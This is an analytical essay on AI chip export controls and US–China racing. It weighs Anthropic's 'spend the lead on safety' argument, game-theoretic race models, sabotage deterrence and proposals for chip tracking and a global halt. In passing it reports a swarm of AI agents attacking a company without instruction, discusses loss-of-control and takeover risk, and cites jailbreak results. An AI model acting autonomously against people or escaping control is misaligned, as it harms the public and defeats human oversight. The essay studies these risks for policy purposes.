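Slowing down the rival is better for safety than speeding up the leader, even when both produce the same lead, because it leaves more time for research. Suppose that American developers are due to reach superintelligence in 2030 and Chinese developers in 2031. Controls that delay the Chinese until 2032 create a two-year lead, and so does a crash programme that brings the American date forward to 2029. With the controls, researchers have until 2030 to work out how to control such a system, or until 2032 if the Americans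 use their whole lead for that work. The crash programme gives them a year less in each case, until 2029 or 2031.

Critics attacked other parts of the essay. A critique in Lawfare doubted that deep learning would bring superintelligence as soon as 2027, and noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, points out that his plan for a government takeover of the leading laboratories assumes AI will remain controllable, and that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened this assumption. It adds that the United States loosened its export controls, contrary to the security response he expected. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that presenting AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous race he describes more likely.

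### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, answered the case for racing on its own terms. They don't defend its premises, but borrow them from Aschenbrenner and others and work out what follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons.
2. Governments understand this and put their own survival first.
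3. A government that expects to lose the race therefore has reason to spy on the leader's project, or to attack it before it is finished.
4. An advantage that large requires AI to improve extremely fast. If progress were gradual, rivals would keep up or intervene.
5. Fast progress makes loss of control more likely, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and there is little time to find new ones. A race also draws resources away from this work. And a system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it.
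6. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might not preserve democracy.
7. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, as long as it trusts the other side to hold back.

The third step is partly guesswork about how governments would behave. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were falling behind regularly resorted to force, but they acknowledge that Chinese policy in such a race is hard to predict. Attacking a nuclear power would also be extraordinarily dangerous, but they reply that a government might expect a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike to stay limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely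 to turn into a war.

The fifth step, which matters most for loss of control, is that this risk is greater in the kind of world that would make racing attractive. It doesn't depend on any estimate of how likely loss of control is. Someone who expects slow progress can reject this step, but then has much less reason to race.

The last step makes the race a "trust dilemma", a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. The table gives one state's payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's example.

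| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, so a government needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis also works if governments prefer mutual restraint only slightly. The structure of the game does stay the same, but governments need much more trust. If mutual restraint is worth 2.5 instead of 10, a government must be at least 67% confident.

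### Denying chips without racing

Katzke and Futerman argue against a race to superintelligence, not against export controls. They describe the dominant American aim as keeping a general technological advantage over China, and say this need not involve such a race. They also say international cooperation could use controls on compute as one of its tools.

One of Katzke and Futerman's examples can even support denying chips to China. An American government is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the government holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares only about its survival would go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. But if chip controls cut the chance of China building it to 5%, the same government would wait. Katzke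 and Futerman don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their numbers that controls could give the United States a reason not to race.

The problem is that China responds, and Katzke and Futerman suggest it might do so by attacking. They think the United States can pursue superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if China is unaware of what is at stake, is fooled about American progress, or believes it has a good chance of winning. Effective chip controls rule out the third condition.

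This is a problem for anyone who wants a long lead so that there is more time for safety work. In a close race, China has less reason to attack, but neither side has time to be careful. A two-year lead could let American developers spend months on testing, but China would have the same months to steal the system or destroy the data centres. Katzke and Futerman's argument counts against denying chips when the United States is using the lead to seek a decisive advantage.

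This objection applies fully to Aschenbrenner's programme, which combines a long lead with a government project whose success China would have good reason to fear. It applies much less to the Gladstone plan, because that plan pairs export controls with a legal limit on American training runs. Suleyman would have let chip sales continue to buyers who accepted his conditions. Amodei's testimony falls somewhere in between, because he supported standards that might slow American companies but did not want them to give up the national lead.

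But China's response depends on what its government believes about American intentions, and chip controls look much the same whether Washington plans to race or to wait. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman thought the idea had not yet had much influence on policy, but officials in Beijing could read the recommendation alongside the export rules. If those officials had put the chance of American restraint at 30%, and the recommendation and the rules together lowered their estimate to 5%, then under the payoffs in the table China would switch from holding back to racing.

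Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to solve this problem because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That difference is doubtful while frontier developers are companies that sell their models to the public, because they train their commercial systems on the same chips, and in the same kind of data centres, that a race to superintelligence would need.

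## Anthropic's argument that a lead can be spent on safety

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei said a national lead would give the United States time to regulate American companies. Between October 2024 and November 2026, he and his colleagues at Anthropic developed a fuller argument, in which chip controls create a lead over China and American developers use part of it to make their systems safe. They usually gave more space to other reasons for the controls. Their main fear was that the Chinese government would use powerful AI to repress its own people and dominate other countries.

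### Chips and the balance of power

In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), an essay mostly about the benefits of AI, Amodei proposed a way to counter the danger of authoritarian rule. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

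In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first administration, argued in the Wall Street Journal for stronger controls. They wanted to preserve America's strategic advantage and noted that Huawei's best AI chips were much weaker than Nvidia's.

Later that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the American frontier, and some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got the chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and the world would be "unipolar",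 at least for a time. The United States and its allies might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI.

This argument is about military balance. It doesn't depend on the leader being careful, and it even gives the leader a reason to hurry.

### Six months out of two years

Amodei made the safety argument a few days later, when Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, asked him how someone who had warned about AI races could support export controls. He replied that he worried most about an even race, in which the United States and China would both keep pushing AI forward for its economic and military value. He also agreed with opponents of AI legislation who warned that China would jump ahead if America slowed down.

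He hoped that export controls would give American developers time to work on safety without losing their lead. If the United States were two years ahead, they could perhaps spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. He wanted to protect against misuse, such as biological attacks, and against the "autonomous dangers" of the systems themselves. He admitted that the plan might be futile. He also expected that the United States would need to accelerate somewhat, which would leave less time to be careful.

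Amodei would spend six months of a two-year lead on safety and keep the other eighteen to stay ahead of a government he doesn't trust with powerful AI. At that proportion, a one-year lead would leave three months for safety. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can spend its whole lead on safety because it only needs to finish first. Someone who worried only about loss of control would want developers to spend more of the lead on safety than Amodei would.

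He thought two years was the largest gap the United States could achieve. Even that would require American companies to stop the Chinese government from stealing their best models, which he called "quite challenging". He hoped that American counterintelligence and the models' own skill at cybersecurity would help. Chips would still matter after a theft, because running a stolen model is fairly easy but developing the next one is much harder.

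Schneider also raised Nvidia's argument that restricting its sales creates customers for Huawei. Amodei conceded that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. His reply is weaker if powerful AI takes longer to arrive. He later added that China would build its own chip industry whatever the United States sold it, so American chips would only help Chinese AI developers in the meantime.

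Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, so research done during those six months might also prevent an accident in China. But Chinese developers would have to adopt the methods, and Amodei said DeepSeek's model had no safeguards against giving out information about biological weapons.

### Why the law can bind American rivals

Amodei proposed legislation to address competition among American AI companies. A safety law passed by Congress would bind OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and Anthropic alike, and each would know that the others were taking the same precautions. Even the threat of a law could help, because a company that looked careless beside a responsible rival would attract regulators' attention.

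The earlier example with two rivals shows why he needs both policies. Chip controls alone raised the leader's safety only from 0.6 to 0.7, because an American rival was close behind. If a law also made that rival equally careful, the leader could choose 0.9. With the law but no chip controls, the leader would stay at 0.6.

No such authority has power over the United States and China, which Amodei said were in "Hobbesian international anarchy". He had heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when American delegations raised AI safety. He supported further attempts and thought treaties or shared goals might make things 10% safer, but he expected both governments to race by default.

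He said that a truly convincing demonstration that AI posed an imminent danger to human civilisation might change this. The existing arguments were, in his view, strong enough to take the risk seriously, but nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause. He told people who wanted a pause that their first priority should be producing such evidence.

The most persuasive evidence by that standard may come only from systems that are already very dangerous, which would leave little time to act on it. Chinese officials may also distrust a warning from an American company that has lobbied to deny chips to China.

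### A larger lead and a law to use it

In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. He wanted the American lead to be as large as possible for national security reasons. He also said Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by entities in restricted regions such as China. This policy left less room for a kind of trade Amodei had recommended on ChinaTalk, in which Chinese users would rent American models for work such as drug development.

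A month later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei divided the dangers of powerful AI into five groups. He discussed chips mainly under the danger that governments or companies would use AI to seize power. He called refusing to sell China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres "perhaps the most important single action" available against that danger. To stop AI systems from acting on their own against people, he recommended better training methods, research into how models work internally, monitoring and legislation.

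At the end of the essay, he linked the two dangers by arguing that denying autocracies chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully, while a common legal framework managed the race between their companies. But he wanted only a "slight moderation" in the pace of development, and thought slowing it substantially was untenable.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) set a target of a 12-to-24-month American lead over China by 2028. Anthropic thought the United States might lock in that lead if it tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. The paper estimated the current lead at several months or more. In its favourable scenario, American companies release much more capable models in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

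Most of the paper is about repression, cyberattacks and military power, but in one passage Anthropic argues that a close race could weaken safety. If Chinese laboratories were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries might release models sooner, without prudent safety measures, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that a larger American lead would improve the chances of useful talks with China about safety.

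As evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. The test measured how models respond to attempted misuse, so it is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek could keep control of a much more capable system.

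In the paper, Anthropic says the lead would give democracies time to set rules and norms, but it doesn't say how many months of that lead American developers should use for safety work or who would make them do it.

Anthropic had concentrated on transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results but don't limit how fast they go. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed. Amodei had recommended rigorous standards in 2023, but the new proposal was much more specific about how to make companies use a lead for safety. He also urged democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, mainly to keep their military and economic advantage.

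By July, Anthropic was warning that its Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Chip controls could make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run copied models, but they couldn't remove the models those companies learned from.

### What changed between January and September 2026

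Amodei (2026) abandoned the idea of a slight moderation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models for two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

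Loss of control therefore became a central reason for slowing down. Amodei thought another year or two of safety research before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt to coordinate with China. In January he had seen no way to convince authoritarian countries to stop.

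In January, Anthropic described the lead as a buffer that democracies could spend on safety. In September, Amodei also described it as a limit on how much they could slow down, warning that Chinese projects would overtake American companies that slowed by more than their lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's conclusion that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to pace effectively.

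Amodei's requests on chips changed less. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists them as an end to sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling and measures against unauthorised distillation. But he now gave two reasons to fear a Chinese lead, according to a passage reproduced in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). The first was that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". The second was that even if those projects avoided an accident, China could dominate democracies militarily. He had briefly raised the danger of unsafe Chinese systems earlier, with ChinaTalk.

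The Hugging Face attack fits poorly with that description of American companies. The developer was American and had plenty of chips, so stricter controls on China would not have prevented it. Such controls could help only indirectly, by making American companies more willing to slow down.

The plan's dates are also hard to reconcile. According to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), Amodei expected his measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. But he thought a very dangerous swarm was possible within a year. If he is right about both, American developers would have to start slowing down before they had gained most of the extra lead.

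In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include tests, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei still wanted the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

### Spending a lead or compounding it

A developer can use a lead to be careful or to get further ahead. The 2025 DeepSeek essay and the 2028 paper both describe the second use. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that AI will increasingly help build its successors. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028.

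A lead can grow even when the leading developers are being careful. If American developers limit themselves to nine months' worth of normal progress each year, and chip controls limit Chinese developers to six, the lead grows by three months a year even though the Americans give up three months of progress for safety. Anthropic's scenario, however, describes American companies making step-change advances while governments speed up the adoption of AI, with no restraint of this kind.

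Compounding also means that the leader gives up more by pausing. If AI assistance let the leader progress twice as fast as its rival, six months of work would add six months to the lead. A six-month pause would instead subtract six months, leaving the leader a year worse off than if it had carried on. The leader would therefore be most tempted to continue when AI was improving fastest, which is also when people would most need time to check it. The speed limits Amodei proposed in November address this directly, because they would stop AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself. They would help only if Congress passed them or the leading companies all accepted them.

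Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but reads the January essay as a commitment to racing, because Amodei wrote that others would go ahead regardless. He also thinks that describing China so aggressively as an adversary makes a good outcome less likely. Amodei has since called for a slowdown, which answers part of the criticism, but he has kept the adversarial language.

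### How much lead would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, estimated that the risk of AI takeover would be roughly 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead. This is one researcher's judgement, but it suggests that a short lead would leave a very large danger even when the leading company says it wants to use its lead for safety.

His estimate concerns Anthropic's own lead, which chip controls on China might not lengthen if the nearest rival is American. It also doesn't include how much each extra month would reduce the risk. If a year's lead reduced the risk to 5%, longer leads would be extremely valuable, but if it reduced the risk only to 18%, most of the danger would come from something that time alone doesn't fix.

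Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to feel comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Many said they wanted stricter controls first. She argues that the fear of losing to China depends on much more than measured gaps between models, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. A stated threshold would partly address this. If Anthropic considered a 12-month lead enough, for example, it could say which precautions American companies should adopt as soon as they had that lead.

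ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind. Amodei's original proportion would leave less than two months of that for safety. Even if American companies used the whole lead for safety, they would fall well short of the one or two extra years he wanted in September, unless they increased the lead or China slowed down too.

China might slow down even without an agreement, though. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader, because they learn from American models, published ideas and methods that American companies have already tested. Without this help, they would be an estimated 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would go roughly six months without new ones to learn from, so the gap might not shrink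 much.

But delaying a release gives a company more time to test a model before the public can use it, while the company's own systems keep improving. A delay offers little protection against a system that escapes during training or testing.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can slow down without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A ninefold advantage is a little over three doublings, so American developers could move half their compute from building more capable models to safety work and lose only one doubling. If each doubling produces a similar gain in capability, they would keep most of their lead. This is a stronger case for chip controls than one based on a lead measured in months, because the controls help maintain the compute advantage and developers can use compute directly for safety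 work. The advantage could still shrink if the controls failed, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

China's response could also limit how large a useful lead can be. Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard warns that Beijing might act before an overwhelming American lead became permanent. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he wanted to use a lead to negotiate "safe deployment for everyone" from a position of strength, rather than to crush America's adversaries. Salib (2026) replies in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The United States might therefore need a lead it could eventually give up in return for verified limits.

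### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose chip supply it wants to restrict. Chinese models often cost much less than American ones, and NDTV reports that they threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied having said anything like that. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because the controls reduce its sales.

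The criticism grew after September 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. In an article from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, republished by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the AI researcher Liu Shaoshan said that technology companies gain in the short term from exaggerating AI's power and danger. Xiang Ligang, another commentator in the article, said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold back its development.

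Amodei has several replies. In January he wrote that Anthropic had supported export controls and regulation even when this put it at odds with the US government, and despite warnings that this could hurt the company. But he added that the company's value had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing this, so the stance can't have cost it much. The transparency laws that Anthropic supported in California and New York don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it harder to argue that it supported them to keep out small competitors.

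In November he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. One visible example is its refusal to serve customers with Chinese owners, though this also benefits the company by making it harder for Chinese rivals to copy its models.

Chip controls could reduce the risk of losing control of AI even if every company that supported them wanted only to weaken its competitors. Motives matter more when a company that has gained a lead must decide whether to give some of it up. A company that wanted the lead for profit would be likely to keep it, so the argument is much stronger if the law requires companies to give some of it up. Karpf mainly questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Amodei raises a similar doubt in his own case for legislation, because he expects commercial competition to make it harder for companies to work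 on safety.

### Altman and Hassabis

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, shares Amodei's concern about loss of control. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Altman named it as one of two major risks, the other being too much power in the hands of one person or company, and that he wanted safety techniques to stay ahead of what models can do. After Amodei's September essay, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

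Altman has been much more doubtful about chip controls. In August 2025 he told reporters his instinct was that export controls don't work, because China could build its own chip factories or find other ways around them. If he is right, American companies can't rely on the controls to give them time. A slowdown would then depend more on whatever advantage the companies have without the controls, or on an agreement with China.

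Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has emphasized coordination more. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said that a somewhat slower pace would help society get AI right, but that it would require developers to coordinate. Amodei, on the same panel, answered that competition with China stood in the way. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the pace of AI would be up to him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out.

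They would also need OpenAI, xAI and Meta. The blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support for the September proposal. But Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

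## Proposals to control chips as nuclear material is controlled

Amodei and Aschenbrenner wanted chip controls to keep the United States ahead of China. Two proposals from spring 2025 would use such controls for other purposes, and both borrow ideas from how nuclear material is controlled.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists. It proposes restraining China through the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

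*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) proposed that governments locate and monitor chips so that they could halt dangerous AI development everywhere, including in the United States. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They think that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, the default outcome is loss of control, probably ending in human extinction.

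### Keeping chips from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the chip part of their plan "compute security". It has three layers:

1. **Licences.** Anyone selling a high-end chip applies for a licence that identifies the chip, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record might be exempt if they report every resale or move. Officials then have a list of where each chip should be.
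2. **Inspections.** Officers visit data centres and compare the chips on site with the list. Between visits, cameras that reveal tampering watch the chips, while satellites look for undeclared data centres. Officials also check that chips listed as scrapped really are out of use. Violators face fines, prosecution or a ban on further purchases.
3. **Firmware.** This is the software closest to the hardware, and manufacturers can update it without redesigning the chip. It could make a chip report its location and shut down if someone moves it across a forbidden border or tampers with it. A chip might also need regular cryptographic permission to keep working, or connect only to approved chips, so that a smuggler couldn't join thousands of them into one cluster.

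They don't expect these measures to stop all smuggling, only to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can deliver.

The controls target "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. This part of the plan is relevant to loss of control because one person could release a capable AI agent without safeguards and instruct it to survive and spread. Chip controls offer limited protection once a model exists, so the plan also calls for tighter security around models.

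*Superintelligence Strategy* is ambiguous about whether its controls are aimed at China. Its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and sends them on to China, so the inspections it proposes would help enforce the American controls on China. But the plan doesn't try to make the United States the only country with capable AI. It would protect American models against well-funded terrorists but not Chinese intelligence, partly because closing every route for state espionage could take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies.

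### Sabotage as a brake on great powers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on deterrence to manage rivalry between great powers. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project. They could start with espionage, then secretly sabotage training runs, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with computer viruses and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre.

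The plan deals with accidental loss of control mainly in this part. They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think people would probably lose control of a recursion run at full speed.

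Such a project would endanger a rival whether the system escaped its makers' control or obeyed them, so the rival would have reason to stop it. The threat of sabotage is meant to delay superintelligence until governments can agree on slow recursive self-improvement under joint supervision.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, think a government may attack rather than fall far behind. This view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's goal of a long American lead. Yet they also want Western countries to make more chips at home, and they consider chip production a suitable area for competition. They call setting the thresholds for escalation a "wicked" problem, one that has no final solution and needs continual adjustment.

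### An off switch that covers every country

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. Governments would build it before agreeing to use it. Once they agreed, a pause of months or years would give them time to prepare a moratorium that might last decades. Some safe uses of AI would continue.

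Controlling chips is the main way to enforce a halt. Governments would find the large clusters, keep track of the chips in them and check what the chips were being used for. Barnett and Scher suggest studying whether power use, or limits on the connections between chips, could show that a cluster wasn't training a forbidden model. They prefer checks that reveal as little as possible about the owner's other work.

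The proposed treaty could place the same obligations on every party. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less equal, since it recognises five nuclear-armed states while the other members give up such weapons and accept inspections. The proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* is closer to the nuclear model, because the great powers would keep advanced AI while denying it to others.

Export controls on China still have a role, and Barnett and Scher list keeping them tight as one way to concentrate AI development in the United States. With a large lead, the American government could halt its own companies' AI development first and use the time to negotiate with China. With a small lead or none, the two countries would probably have to stop together. Amodei, by contrast, wanted developers to use part of a lead to make their systems safe.

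Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three other paths. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Path | Risk of losing control | Risk of war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | Medium |
| US government project to win the race | High | High |

### Objections to the threat of sabotage

Barnett and Scher doubt that mutual sabotage would be stable, because it works only while governments can see and reach each other's projects. They probably can while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but that might not last. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI inspectors could eventually examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. The paper calls this idea speculative, and the rival would also have to let the inspectors in.

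Another difficulty is that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for foreign governments to spy on the project and damage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept this and recommend a level in between. But they also expect AI to give small groups hacking abilities that only states and top experts have now. If that happens, there may be no level of security that stops terrorists and still lets governments in.

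Another concern is the risk of war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist anyway, not advocating attacks on other countries' data centres. To keep a clash from growing, they want governments to build data centres far from cities, favour cyberattacks over missiles and explain in advance how they would escalate.

These precautions would reduce the damage if governments followed them, but they don't show that the threat would deter anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* says one advantage of covert sabotage is that it can pass for an ordinary fault in a training run. A government that mistakes sabotage for a fault will fix it and carry on, because it can't be deterred by a threat it doesn't know about. Covert attacks could still delay loss of control.

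Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other and continue in secret. The Off Switch is partly an answer to the second objection, because it would provide a way to verify compliance. The first objection remains, and Barnett and Scher consider winning over key decision-makers the hardest part of their plan.

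### How far chips resemble uranium

The comparison rests on two similarities. Few companies can make advanced chips, just as few countries can enrich uranium. Quantity also matters for both. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests, and likens this to a bomb's yield increasing with more fissile material.

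Inspectors can distinguish ordinary reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring how enriched it is, but no similar test works on a chip, because the same chip can be used to run a customer service chatbot or to train a dangerous model. Inspectors would need to know what a chip is being used for as well as where it is. Private companies also buy chips in huge numbers for ordinary business.

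The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly, while the number of chips needed for a given model falls as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubled every year, the rate Amodei gave in 2023, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,100 in five years and about 100 in ten, even without faster chips. This is a much bigger problem for a halt lasting decades than for a rule meant to delay a rival for two years. Barnett and Scher acknowledge the problem and suggest discouraging or forbidding research on algorithms. Such research would be much harder to police than chips, though a shortage of chips for experiments might also slow it.

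The comparison with nuclear material fails most clearly because someone who steals a trained model can copy it without limit, which is impossible with uranium. An inspector could account for every chip in a country and still miss a stolen model running on a few of them.

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because a manufacturer can design a chip to report its location or disable itself. Companies replace their chips often as faster ones appear, so new security features would spread through the supply within a few years.

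### What a list of chips can prove

Both proposals assume that governments could check compliance with an agreement on AI if they knew where the chips were. A government that knew what a rival's large clusters were doing wouldn't have to rely on the rival's promises. It would also be less likely to attack a data centre that only ran consumer services.

The list would have to be nearly complete. By CSIS's figures for the end of 2025, a list that missed just over 2% of China's AI chips could leave out the 100,000 needed for a frontier model. A hidden cluster of that size would need a large building and a lot of power, which satellites might detect. But Barnett and Scher ask whether analysts can tell an AI data centre from any other in satellite images, and chips inside military bases would be even harder to inspect.

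Denying chips to China could make such a list harder to compile. The American system would record the chips that American companies sell, but the controls give China a reason to make its own. American licences don't cover those chips, and Nvidia can't add tracking to them. Barnett and Scher warn that once countries can make their own chips, the concentrated supply chain will no longer provide a means of control.

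The two aims also require different information. To enforce export controls, BIS needs to show that American chips aren't in China, while inspectors checking an agreement need to know how many chips are in China, including those made there. If the controls worked perfectly, American records would list no chips in China, so inspectors couldn't get that count from them.

Amodei argues that China would have built its own chip industry anyway. If so, the controls add little to this problem, but any agreement would still need inspectors in Chinese chip factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* is more hopeful, and expects that China might guard its own chips more closely if the United States began to treat chips like nuclear material, because neither country wants terrorists to have them. The paper cites the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical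 weapons material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

That programme is an encouraging precedent for keeping chips from terrorists. It is a weaker one for an agreement between rivals, because Russia already had its own nuclear weapons, and the United States wasn't asking it to accept a lasting disadvantage. The United States would be asking China to open its data centres while refusing to sell it the best chips.

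The United States could instead sell China chips with tracking built in, similar to Suleyman's proposal to sell chips on conditions. This would tell the United States more about China's compute but would also increase that compute. China would want proof that the chips contained no back doors, and Barnett and Scher list how to provide it among their open questions.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act in late 2026

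Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply, which a smuggler can delay but can't make arrive sooner than the distance allows. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and even light in a vacuum would take 17 milliseconds to go there and back.

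Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from most of China, but not to identify the building a chip is in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* notes that Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips.

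On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, a cryptographic check also confirms that the hardware is genuine. The older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, lack this check, so their reports may be easier to fake.

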